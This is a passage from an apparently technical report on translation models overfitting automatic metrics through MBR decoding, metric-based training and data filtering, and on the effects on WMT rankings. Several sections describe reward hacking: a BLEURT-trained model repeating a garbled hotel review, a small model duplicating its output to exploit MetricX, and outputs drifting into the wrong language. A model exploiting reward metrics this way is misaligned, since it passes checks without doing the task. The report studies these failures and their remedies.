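If each metric has its own faults, a translation that scores well on many metrics should be less likely to exploit the faults of any one. Kovacs and colleagues tested this by ranking the 128 candidates by every metric and choosing the one with the best average rank. They also tried a two-step method that takes less compute, using QE metrics to cut the pool to 32 candidates and then MBR decoding to choose among those.

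| Method of choosing | XCOMET-XXL | chrF | BLEU | MQM error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 82.3 | 57.2 | 26.4 | 1.52 |
| Average rank, neural and surface metrics | 85.2 | 57.4 | 25.7 | 1.27 |
| Average rank, neural metrics only | 85.8 | 56.1 | 24.0 | 1.28 |
| Two steps, several neural metrics | 86.0 | 55.1 | 22.9 | 1.27 |
| Two steps, MetricX-QE then MetricX | 85.6 | 50.7 | 18.5 | 1.53 |

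The broad combinations, which included MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and YiSi, reduced the error by about a sixth, a significant improvement over greedy decoding. Combining MetricX with its own QE version brought no improvement. This fits the error model described earlier, in which averaging cancels errors that differ between metrics but leaves errors shared by metrics in the same family. Adding BLEU, chrF and other surface metrics made no visible difference to the raters, so the neural metrics were apparently varied enough on their own.

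XCOMET was not used in any of these combinations, and its scores did not separate the good outputs from the bad ones. An output with an MQM error of 1.27 scored 85.2, while one with an error of 1.53 scored 85.6. The combinations made up only of neural metrics also left out chrF, whose scores did separate good outputs from bad. They fell by 1 or 2 points when the translations improved and by 6.5 when they did not. But the size of the fall is not a reliable guide, because chrF also fell by 4.8 points in the English–German experiment where choosing with BLEURT improved the translations.

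Choosing with many metrics also makes evaluation harder. The first combination in the table used BLEU, chrF, BLEURT and COMET-22, so a team that adopts it can no longer use any of them as a held-out metric.

### How selection distorts scores for individual passages

The English–Chinese example that opens this report comes from a larger set of experiments by Pombal and colleagues. Besides COMET, they tried three other utility metrics on the same 20 candidates per passage.

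| Output | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| Chosen with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 |
| Chosen with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| Chosen with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| Chosen with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

For English–Chinese, choosing translations with COMET greatly raised the COMET score but slightly lowered the BLEURT score, and choosing with BLEURT had the opposite effect. This result was an exception, so it is weak evidence that the two metrics are useful checks on each other. In English–German, German–English and Chinese–English, choosing with either metric raised the score on the other. Even for English–Chinese, the small drop in BLEURT disappeared when Pombal and colleagues used 50 candidates instead of 20, or a model with 70 billion parameters instead of 7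 billion.

Choosing with BLEU did not even raise BLEU here, because a high score against 20 model translations doesn't guarantee a high score against a human translation. With 50 candidates, choosing with BLEU raised BLEU from 44.46 to 45.49.

Pombal and colleagues compared two ways of improving on the 7-billion-parameter model's greedy output to see how selection affects individual passages. When they switched to the 70-billion-parameter model, which involves no metric, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of passages. Agreement fell to the 63% mentioned earlier when they instead chose translations with COMET. Since the two metrics had also disagreed on many passages without selection, the main change was that the disagreements now tended to favour COMET.

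Passages whose chrF score did not change gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Between ordinary systems, people would prefer the one with a COMET lead of that size about 95% of the time. Choosing with BLEURT shifted COMET scores in the same way, though less strongly, so COMET would be a biased check on a system that used BLEURT.

These translations had no human ratings, so Pombal and colleagues used WMT's 2024 English–Chinese data, which included them. They compared both GPT-4 and a Tower system that chose its output with COMET against the same four systems, none of which had used COMET. COMET gave the Tower system a larger advantage than the human scores justified. GPT-4 and Tower differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment with one model, but it supports the same conclusion. Pombal and colleagues also used this pattern as the basis for MINTADJUST, their method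 for correcting inflated scores.

LLM judges have the same problem. Choosing Chinese–English translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, and InstructScore, another LLM-based metric, improved slightly. COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. The two LLM-based metrics disagreed with the other two, and without human ratings nobody can tell which pair was right.

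### Why the human results differ

The two studies with professional raters differed in almost every part of their design:

| | Freitag and colleagues | Kovacs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 375-million-parameter translation model | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Main utility metric | BLEURT | MetricX |
| Samples per passage | 1,000 | 128 |
| Ordinary output for comparison | Beam search | Greedy decoding |
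| Ratings of each passage | Averaged over raters | One rater |
| MQM error, human translation | 0.388 (English–German) | 1.80 |
| MQM error, ordinary output | 2.030 (English–German) | 1.52 |

Kovacs and colleagues think the most likely reason is the strength of the model. In 2022, the ordinary output was much worse than a human translation, so selecting with a metric could avoid many mistakes. Gemini's greedy translations had fewer errors than the human references, particularly in fluency. If neural metrics mainly help a system write more fluently, they can do little for a model that is already fluent, and the harm from their flaws may outweigh the benefit.

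This is plausible, but neither study tested it directly. The experiment with two model sizes did vary model strength, and the weaker model did worse with MBR decoding. Both findings could be true if the method helps most in a middle range, where the model produces some very good candidates but doesn't reliably rank them first. Testing this would require human ratings of MBR output from models ranging from weak to very strong. The 2022 error counts fit poorly with the idea that neural metrics help only with fluency, since mistranslations and omissions fell as well.

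More recent evidence supports part of the explanation. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested whether QE metrics could find the translation with the highest human score. For each text, taken from WMT's 2025 evaluation, they randomly chose eight systems' translations from a field that included several leading language models. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. For English–Chinese, six QE metrics succeeded between 14% and 18% of the time, and for Russian the QE metrics also did little better than guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the translations two at a time, succeeded 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian.

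The ratings must contain some usable information, because the LLM judge found it. Neural metrics therefore seem unreliable at ranking good translations, which would make them poor guides for a strong model. But Wu and colleagues compared translations from different systems, and choosing among samples from a single model may be easier or harder.

The choice of utility metric may also matter. Kovacs and colleagues estimated how BLEURT would have performed without having people rate output chosen with it. They took translations that people had already rated, scored them against all 128 pseudo-references, as MBR decoding would, and correlated each metric's scores with the MQM ratings. They concluded that no other single metric was likely to do much better overall. But for English–German, the correlation was 0.134 for BLEURT and 0.089 for MetricX, so BLEURT might have been the better choice for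 the language pair where BLEURT succeeded in 2022. They call the simulation imperfect because it covered only translations that one of their methods had already chosen.

Language alone is an unlikely cause, since both studies included English–German. In the 2024 ratings for that pair, the error was 2.22 for greedy decoding, 2.38 for output chosen with MetricX and 2.07 for output chosen with COMET-22. Kovacs and colleagues also suspected that unfamiliar material, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, had made the metrics less reliable. When they split the German and Chinese results by type of text, they found no clear effect.

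Rater error could explain some of the difference, especially for small gaps such as 1.52 against 1.59. In the 2024 study, the same person rated every version of a passage, which makes the comparison fairer, but no second rater could catch that person's mistakes. Random errors are less likely to explain why accuracy got worse while style improved, or why the broad combinations of metrics did clearly better.

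### Reducing overfitting to the utility metric

Researchers are still looking for ways to keep MBR decoding from favouring the metric it uses to choose translations. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) began by measuring the problem with a 418-million-parameter model and 256 candidates for each English–German passage. When they chose translations with COMET, COMET scores rose by 8.0 points over ordinary sampled output, CometKiwi by 4.9 and BLEURT by 3.3, while BLEU fell by 0.5. They found similar imbalances with four other utility metrics and with two variants of MBR decoding.

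They call this overfitting, but uneven scores alone don't show that the translations are worse than they appear. The utility metric will usually rise the most, as the error model predicts. A small fall in BLEU isn't strong evidence of harm either, since professional translators preferred output that had lost 8.9 BLEU points.

Their remedy works on the table of scores that compares every candidate with every pseudo-reference. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, rewrites this table, M, as a product of three matrices:

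M = U Σ Vᵀ

The table of scores can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each one explains. Each pattern gives one number to every candidate and one to every pseudo-reference, and the product of the two is the pattern's contribution to their cell. Soetedjo and colleagues first put all the scores on a standard scale. They then rebuild the table from only the strongest one, two or three patterns and choose the candidate with the highest average, as before. They expect the strong patterns to reflect real agreement among the translations and the weak ones to reflect noise in the metric.

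In the three-candidate example, keeping only the strongest pattern would change the choice from "The train is late." to "The train is delayed." That pattern separates the two correct translations from the wrong one, and "The train is delayed." is the further of the two from "The train has left."

When Soetedjo and colleagues used BLEURT as the utility metric and kept one pattern, BLEURT fell by 1.0 point compared with ordinary MBR decoding, while BLEU rose by 0.6, chrF by 0.2 and COMET by 0.1. These gains shrank as the researchers kept more patterns. With BLEU as the utility metric, the method didn't help. In one sentence, it translated "duties or customs" as "Zölle oder Zölle", repeating the German word for customs duties, while ordinary MBR decoding used two different words.

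The gains are small, and Soetedjo and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so it is unknown whether readers would notice an improvement. The method may also fail to remove some of the metric's biases. If the metric consistently overrates fluent but inaccurate translations, this affects a candidate's scores against every pseudo-reference, so it may form one of the strongest patterns and remain after the filtering.

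Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated 1,024 candidate translations per sentence to find out which sentences benefit from a large pool. They used COMET-22 both to choose translations and to evaluate them, and warned that gains measured this way may not carry over to other metrics. For one small translation model, uncertainty about the next word correlated at 0.69 with the gain from a larger pool. The correlation fell to 0.43 when CometKiwi was used to choose and COMET-22 to evaluate. Some of the apparent link between uncertainty and better translation may therefore come from using COMET-22 for both steps.

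*Quit While You're Ahead* (September 2026), a paper on generating fewer candidates, separates selection from evaluation more carefully. It selects translations with COMET-22 or CometKiwi and reports their scores only to show whether the faster method still finds translations that score well on the selection metric. It measures translation quality with chrF++, XCOMET, MetricX and GEMBA, run here on an open Google model. XCOMET is closely related to both selection metrics, and the 2024 ratings showed that XCOMET and MetricX can both give a worse translation a higher score after neural selection. If all four scores rise, chrF++ and GEMBA therefore provide most of the additional evidence.

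## Experiments that train a model on one metric

MBR decoding can only choose among translations that a model already produces, whereas training on a metric changes the model. The trained model can produce text it would never have written before, including text that scores well because of a fault in the metric. Some of the resulting failures are so extreme that almost any second metric would detect them, but others are as hard to interpret as the falls in BLEU after MBR decoding.

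### Tuning systems to BLEU

The statistical systems of the early 2000s ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, such as how often a phrase had the same translation in the training data. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a way to set the weights so that the top-ranked candidates scored as well as possible on an automatic metric, usually BLEU. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit, 2008) describes the procedure. For each feature, the software calculates how the error on a set of candidates changes with that feature's weight, then picks the weight that gives the least error.

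Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tested whether BLEU was the right metric to tune for. They tuned one system to many versions of BLEU, NIST (a variant of BLEU that gives rarer word sequences more weight), METEOR and TER, then scored each result on the other metrics and had people judge it. The systems tuned to BLEU or NIST did best on the other metrics. All four metrics compare words with a reference translation, so the human judgments were the only check of a different kind.

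Older, non-neural translation systems had few weights to adjust, which limited how far tuning could distort their output, whereas a neural model has millions. Gehrmann recounts that the first neural models trained on word-overlap metrics learned to produce disfluent text that scored well, and that metrics that measure meaning reduced the problem. Researchers tried BLEURT as a training signal in 2021, a year after its release.

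### How a score enters training

In ordinary training, a model sees a source and a human translation, and raises the probability of each word in that translation. This needs no metric. Minimum risk training usually follows as a second stage. The model writes several translations of each source, a metric scores them against the reference, and training shifts probability towards those with better scores. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, define the risk that training should minimise as:

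R(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | x; θ) × Δ(ŷ, y)

Here x is a source, y is its reference, and ŷ is one of the model's translations. P is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to ŷ, and Δ is a loss that falls as the metric's score rises.

Suppose the model gives "The train is late." a probability of 0.5, "The train is delayed." 0.3 and "The train has left." 0.2, and a metric assigns them losses of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The risk, or expected loss, is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.23. If training changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the risk falls to 0.17. The same calculation would favour a nonsense sentence if the metric gave it a low loss.

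Reinforcement learning has nearly the same objective. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, write it as:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

In this formula, R is a reward, y is the model's own translation and π_θ is the model. Training maximises J, the average reward. If the reward is the negative of the loss, this is the same as minimising the risk. The reward can come from a QE metric, in which case training needs no human translations.

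Liu and colleagues use a common method called GRPO. The model writes a group of translations for each source, eight in their case, and GRPO converts each reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes translations with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely, with a small penalty for moving far from the original model. Rewards of −2, −4, −4 and −6 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do rewards of −2.0, −2.1, −2.1 and −2.2. When a group's translations all score about the same, a slight quirk in the metric can therefore affect training as much as a real difference in quality.

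Preference optimisation and data filtering both use the metric before training starts. In preference optimisation, the metric picks a better and a worse translation of each source, and the model learns to favour the better one. In data filtering, the metric picks the sentence pairs on which the model then trains in the ordinary way.

### BLEURT and the hotel review

Yan and colleagues used minimum risk training to look for faults in metrics. They first trained small translation models conventionally for six directions, to and from English for each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They then trained each model further on one metric at a time, with 12 candidate translations per source sentence, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric.

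The English–German model trained on BLEURT largely stopped translating. It produced the same garbled hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and that review with one extra capital letter for another 386. It begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens". In rough translation, the review says that the hotel's location was excellent and the staff were obliging and "helphelpful", then repeats both points in slightly different words.

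BLEURT gave this review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Tower's ordinary English–German translations in the study by Pombal and colleagues averaged only 0.72 with the same version of BLEURT. Yan and colleagues call such texts as this review universal translations because they score highly whatever the reference is.

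The table shows how much each score changed after training on BLEURT. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative, which is possible with BERTScore and COMET.

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100.0% | −107.5% | −435.0% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −95.1% | −349.4% |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −21.4% | −8.0% |
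| German–English | +0.4% | −1.3% | −0.5% | +2.6% |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7.1% | −0.8% | +12.0% |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −3.7% | −0.6% | +1.0% |

This experiment is the clearest example of a second metric exposing a failure. For English–German, BLEU fell from 28.4 to about zero, far more than legitimate rewording could explain. When Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT to choose translations, raters saw an improvement and BLEU fell by only about a quarter. COMET and BERTScore also exposed the collapse, although COMET was trained on much the same ratings as BLEURT, and BERTScore usually rises and falls with BLEURT. So two metrics can agree closely on ordinary translations without sharing a particular fault.

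A team that checked its BLEURT gain only with a badly chosen second metric, such as BARTScore, would have missed the problem. BARTScore uses a language model to estimate how likely a text is, and Yan and colleagues set it to compare the output with the source for translation from English. For English–Chinese, its score rose by 2.4% while BLEU fell by 97%.

BARTScore was an even worse training target. In five of the six directions, training on it lowered BLEU by at least 98%. The German–English model most often output the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times. BLEURT fell by 76% in that direction, so each of these two metrics detected the most obvious German–English failure caused by training on the other.

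Training on COMET caused no such collapse. For English–German, it raised COMET by 13.4% and BLEURT by 1.7% but lowered BLEU by 14.8%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had shifted towards translations that had the right meaning but used different words from the reference. That is plausible, but the study included no human ratings of the output.

#### Causes and remedies

The hotel review probably came from the translation model's training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews, and several include the sentence "The room was clean and comfortable." A model can easily produce text that appears so often in its training data, and once BLEURT rewarded this text, further training made the model produce it more often.

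This explains what the universal translation is about better than it explains its score. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's own training data has a similar bias, because it comes partly from translation corpora, but they did not test this. BLEURT-20's artificial examples included outputs made of random tokens, which may not have prepared it for fairly fluent text on the wrong subject. Yan and colleagues blame BARTScore's design, because a metric based on how likely a text is tends to reward text that is easy to generate.

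Training longer on BLEURT also did more damage. BLEURT peaked within 550 steps for translation into English, but kept rising for 3,500 steps for English–Chinese and 5,750 for English–German. Early in the English–German run, before the collapse, BLEURT, COMET and the related metric UniTE had all risen, while BLEU and BERTScore had fallen somewhat. A team watching a second metric could have stopped there, though using that metric to choose the stopping point would have given it some influence on the result.

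Yan and colleagues tried two remedies. One mixes the risk with the ordinary training loss:

L = λ × L_MRT + (1 − λ) × L_NLL

L_MRT is the minimum-risk loss and L_NLL is the ordinary loss, which rewards the exact words of the human translation. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed level and the trained metrics rose. The other remedy is to train on two metrics together. Pairing BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET stopped the repeated sentences and made the outputs as varied as the human references.

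Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. Neither gain is strong evidence of better translation, because COMET was a training target and UniTE uses the same underlying language model as COMET. BLEU and BERTScore, which were not used in that training run, held steady. Yan and colleagues point out that their method can find a fault in one metric only if some other metric lacks it.

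### Preference optimisation

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, studied a milder form of training. For each source they had three translations: one from ALMA-13B, the model they wanted to improve, one from GPT-4, and the human reference. A metric marked the best of the three as chosen, c, and the worst as rejected, r. They then trained the model with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), whose loss for one example is:

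L = −log σ(β × log(π(c | x) / π(r | x))) − log π(c | x)

σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the comparison. The left-hand term falls as the chosen translation becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The right-hand term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen translation, and a baseline model was trained with this term alone.

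The results below are averages for translation from English into five languages, with the QE version of XCOMET making the choices.

| Training | XCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 1.83 | 49.49 | 28.28 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen translations | 92.38 | 81.67 | 1.77 | 50.28 | 28.91 |
| CPO, all three sources | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 | 25.63 |
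| CPO, without human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 1.78 | 50.67 | 28.55 |
| CPO, only the model's own translations | 92.87 | 83.47 | 1.66 | 49.11 | 27.57 |

Standard CPO produced the familiar split, with gains on three neural metrics and losses on both surface metrics. Removing the human references from the candidates eliminated the losses. The disagreement therefore depended on both the metric and how the researchers built the training pairs. For translation into English, standard CPO improved all five scores.

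When chrF was used to choose the translations, the reference was always chosen because it matches itself perfectly. CPO then lowered chrF for translation into English from 58.53 to 45.32, and XCOMET-QE from 87.80 to 78.51. Fine-tuning on the same references lowered chrF by only about 1.6 points, and CPO raised chrF to 60.63 when the references were removed from the candidates. A low score on the optimised metric can thus come from unstable training, and here the other metrics fell too.

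In the last row of the table, the candidates were samples from ALMA-13B itself. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues adjusted the pairs so that the chosen translations scored about 5% above the model's usual output and the rejected ones about 10% below. Training on these pairs kept nearly all of the neural gains and most of the chrF score. They recommend the approach partly because the metrics disagree less, but without human ratings they could not show that the translations were better than those from standard CPO. The version without references has the broadest support, since all five metrics improved, but its neural gains are much smaller.

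### When the reward comes from a QE metric

For many languages, human translations are too scarce for the methods above. Liu and colleagues tried to improve translation for such languages by reinforcement learning on untranslated text, using the QE mode of MetricX-24 as the reward. MetricX gives a penalty from 0 to 25, and the reward is the negative of that penalty.

MetricX barely penalised several kinds of bad output. In one example, an English text about making gymnastics safe for athletes should have been translated into Chinese. MetricX gave a Korean translation a penalty of only 2.36 and an English paraphrase 3.08. A Chinese translation with an invented remark about athletes concentrating on training and competition got 2.05. XCOMET gave the Korean translation 97.90 out of 100, so checking MetricX against XCOMET would not have revealed that the output was in the wrong language.

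A model with only half a billion parameters learned to exploit MetricX in another way, by writing every translation twice. MetricX can also take a reference translation as input, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly. The larger models did not learn to do this.

LLaMAX3-8B, an open model for about 100 languages, originally answered in the wrong language 7.67% of the time. After reinforcement learning on MetricX alone, it did so 92.43% of the time.

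Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward. A language identification program looks at each output and gives a reward of −25 if the language is wrong. For the rest, the reward is:

r = r_QE + α × r_WA, with α = 20

The word-alignment score, r_WA, measures how completely the words of the source and the output match in meaning. A separate language model pairs source words with output words that have similar meanings. Precision (P) is the share of output words that have a partner, recall (R) is the share of source words that have one, and r_WA combines them as 2PR / (P + R). Added content lowers precision, and omissions lower recall.

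The ablation below trains LLaMAX3 with one, two or all three parts of the reward. The spBLEU and XCOMET scores are for translation out of a set of representative languages. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on word pieces from a single multilingual tokeniser. XCOMET uses a reference here, and any output in the wrong language automatically gets the lowest score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET with language check |
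|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| All three parts | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The references averaged 62.0 tokens. XCOMET's score of 0.01 in the second row is largely due to the language identification program, since XCOMET alone gave the Korean example a nearly perfect score. spBLEU gives text in the wrong language a low score even without that program, because such text rarely matches the reference.

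With the language check in the reward, XCOMET rose by 5 points above the original model while spBLEU fell by more than 3. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to added content. Average length can't fully explain it, because the original model's outputs were even longer and had a higher spBLEU score. Adding word alignment brought the average length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU above the original model's score. It also lowered XCOMET by 0.6 points, so a team that relied on XCOMET would have chosen the version without word alignment.

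Other values of α show the same trade-off. On the validation set, raising α from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but lowered XCOMET from 73.58 to 72.53. At 25, both scores were lower than at 20. Liu and colleagues chose 20 for its spBLEU score because they thought training on a neural metric may have inflated the neural scores.

Liu and colleagues also used spBLEU to select language directions for training, keeping those where the original model scored between 1 and 20, so the metric was not fully held out. When they trained without that filter, spBLEU still rose from the original model's 15.73 to 17.75, so the filter did not create the gain.

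They also tested the final model without spBLEU. Gemini 3 Flash, used as an LLM judge with references, gave it an average rating of 67.03 across 1,414 language directions, compared with 57.25 for the original LLaMAX3. The judge, too, gave the lowest score to outputs in the wrong language. If the error rates in the table apply to these translations, producing the right language more often explains at most about 3 points of the gain. For translation into Swahili, the share of outputs in the right language rose from 83% to nearly 100%.

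People compared the two models' translations side by side, in random order, for two directions:

| Direction | WALAR better | Equal | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

People preferred the trained model in both directions, which matches the results from spBLEU and the LLM judge. They did not rate the version without word alignment, so the conflict between its XCOMET and spBLEU scores remains unresolved. They also rated only two of the 1,414 directions, although the LLM judge found gains in every group of directions.

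#### Rewards made from several metrics

Other teams add a second metric to the reward to prevent this sort of failure. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models that reason before they translate. When COMET or CometKiwi was the only quality reward, BLEU fell rapidly, and they report vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. When they added BLEU to COMET in the reward, both scores rose together. They take this as confirmation that the translations had become accurate, but both metrics were now training targets, so the joint rise is weak evidence of quality without a third metric or human ratings.

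*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) combines CometKiwi with LaBSE, a model that measures the similarity of sentences in different languages. The two scores had a correlation of 0.528 on 5,060 translations, which the paper takes as evidence that they are not redundant. However, a correlation between scores doesn't show how closely their errors are related. The translations also came from models before training, so they would not reveal a fault in the metrics that appears only once a model starts to exploit it.

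### Why data filtering does less damage

Filtering training data with a metric can only select sentence pairs that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new text and receives a reward for each output, so it can find faults that appear in no existing corpus. Filtering should therefore distort the scores less, and the filtering experiment by Pombal and colleagues supports this.

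For English–Chinese, training on pairs chosen with CometKiwi instead of at random raised chrF from 24.36 to 26.57, BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16 and BLEURT from 59.71 to 62.73. None of these three metrics was used to choose the data. When two ordinary systems differ this much in BLEURT, human raters agree with BLEURT about which is better more than 95% of the time. The BLEURT gain may be slightly inflated because BLEURT shares some training data with CometKiwi. BLEU and chrF share none, and they usually fall when a neural metric is used to select the output. Their rise here makes it likely that the filtered data produced a better model than the random sample.

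CometKiwi filtering improved all nine scores in all four language directions that Pombal and colleagues tested. The other filters were less reliable. For English–German, XCOMET filtering raised the reference-based XCOMET score from 62.34 to 64.91 and BLEURT from 53.61 to 53.97, so a team that checked only BLEURT would probably have accepted the filter. But COMET fell from 69.34 to 65.46, chrF from 50.75 to 39.61 and BLEU from 21.03 to 16.17.

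Choosing the best filter is harder than showing that a filter helps. For English–Chinese, each metric used as a filter favoured the model trained on its own selection. COMET ranked the CometKiwi model first, but those two metrics are closely related. BLEU and chrF are the metrics least connected to any filter, and both also ranked the CometKiwi model first. Its lead over the XCOMET model on chrF was only 0.44 points, and raters agree with chrF less than 60% of the time at a gap of that size. Its 2.00-point lead on BLEU is more persuasive, though BLEU and chrF tend to make the same errors.

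The filters also chose almost entirely different data. Based on the overlap Pombal and colleagues report, the XCOMET and MetricX selections shared only about 30 of their 80,000 pairs, while two random samples of that size from the same pool of 10 million would share about 640. The models may therefore differ in style or subject matter as well as in quality, and those differences may affect each metric differently.

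The results for translation into English are easier to interpret. For both German–English and Chinese–English, all nine scores, including those from XCOMET and MetricX, were highest with CometKiwi filtering. Any bias in XCOMET and MetricX should have favoured the data selected with them, so their scores are fairly strong evidence for CometKiwi in these directions. Human ratings would be the most direct way to settle the English–Chinese comparison, but Pombal and colleagues did not collect any.

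## What the annual translation competitions revealed

WMT's general translation task tests metrics on a larger scale than any of these experiments, although nobody designed it for that purpose. Every year dozens of teams translate the same unseen texts, and many use metrics to train their models or choose their outputs. The organisers rank all the entries automatically, then people rate the most promising ones. If a set of metrics overrates systems built with metrics, those systems should rank lower when people rate them.

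*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes 60 systems. Teams submitted 36, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services. Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding, and nine separately mentioned quality estimation. The organisers had also published CometKiwi scores for the recommended training data to help teams filter it.

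### The Tower system in 2024

Unbabel's 70-billion-parameter Tower model came first in the 2024 automatic ranking in all 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tower won only eight of them in the human evaluation, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, won nine. Several systems can share a win when the ratings don't separate them clearly.

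The organisers think the likely cause is that Tower used COMET for MBR decoding and their ranking also used COMET. The comparison of Tower with GPT-4 by Pombal and colleagues, described earlier, supports this explanation. But Tower was still the best system that any team entered, so the automatic ranking exaggerated a real strength.

### How AutoRank combines five scorers

For 2025 the organisers used a wider set of metrics in their automatic ranking, which they call AutoRank. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, describe five scorers, which they divide into three families:

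- trained metrics with a reference: MetricX-24 and XCOMET
- trained QE metrics: CometKiwi
- LLM judges without a reference: GEMBA, run once on GPT-4.1 and once on Cohere's Command A

For each language pair, the calculation has four steps:

1. Average each scorer's ratings over all the paragraphs a system translated.
2. Put the averages on a common scale. If x is a system's average, its scaled score is z = (x − median) / (Q₁₀₀ − Q₂₅), where the median is taken over all systems, Q₁₀₀ is the best system's average and Q₂₅ is the 25th percentile.
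3. Average the five scaled scores with equal weights.
4. Stretch the results so that the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N.

Measuring from the 25th percentile prevents one terrible system from squeezing all the good ones together at the top, as would happen if the worst system were simply set to 0 and the best to 1. Scaled scores also can't exceed 1, which limits how much a system gains from an inflated score on a single metric.

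The table shows the second and third steps for two of the 37 systems that translated English into Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT is a 7-billion-parameter translation model built on Tencent's Hunyuan. MetricX scores are given as negative numbers, so higher is better for every score in the table.

| Scorer | Median | Q₁₀₀ − Q₂₅ | Shy-hunyuan-MT: score (scaled) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: score (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
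| CometKiwi | 0.552 | 0.132 | 0.658 (0.80) | 0.552 (0.00) |
| XCOMET | 0.247 | 0.168 | 0.388 (0.84) | 0.267 (0.12) |
| MetricX | −8.5 | 4.2 | −5.7 (0.67) | −7.6 (0.21) |
| GEMBA, Command A | 67.7 | 21.3 | 76.3 (0.40) | 79.5 (0.55) |
| GEMBA, GPT-4.1 | 64.1 | 28.4 | 75.0 (0.38) | 84.5 (0.72) |
| Average | | | (0.62) | (0.32) |

Shy-hunyuan-MT has the highest average of all 37 systems, so its AutoRank is 1.0. Gemini's works out at about 5.7.

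The organisers combined these families of metrics because they expected each to fail in different ways. Metrics that use a reference translation tend to match human ratings better when the reference is good, but metrics that don't use one are safer when the reference is poor. GEMBA's instructions name the target language, which should help it catch fluent text in the wrong language.

They also explained why the combination might not be enough. Scores from different learned metrics often correlate highly, and some teams had used GEMBA as a reward in training. The metrics had mostly been validated on single sentences, but here they scored whole paragraphs. GPT-4.1 and Command A, which were used as scorers, were also among the systems being scored.

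Later work supports the concern about correlated metrics. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) scored a large pool of new translations with MetricX, CometKiwi and XCOMET, all without references, and their scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.87. The metrics agreed mainly on which translations were usable and which were broken. On seven language pairs from the 2025 competition, MetricX put about 65% of system pairs in the same order as the human raters, and a weighted combination of all three metrics did no better, at about 63%.

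### Shy-hunyuan-MT in the 2025 human ratings

AutoRank used the five scorers for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated, and Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all 14. The table shows where the raters placed it. The ranks count the human translation as an entry, and a range such as 2–4 means the ratings don't clearly separate a system from its neighbours. Scores are ESA scores from 0 to 100, except for the two pairs marked MQM, where lower is better.

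| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT: rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT: score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
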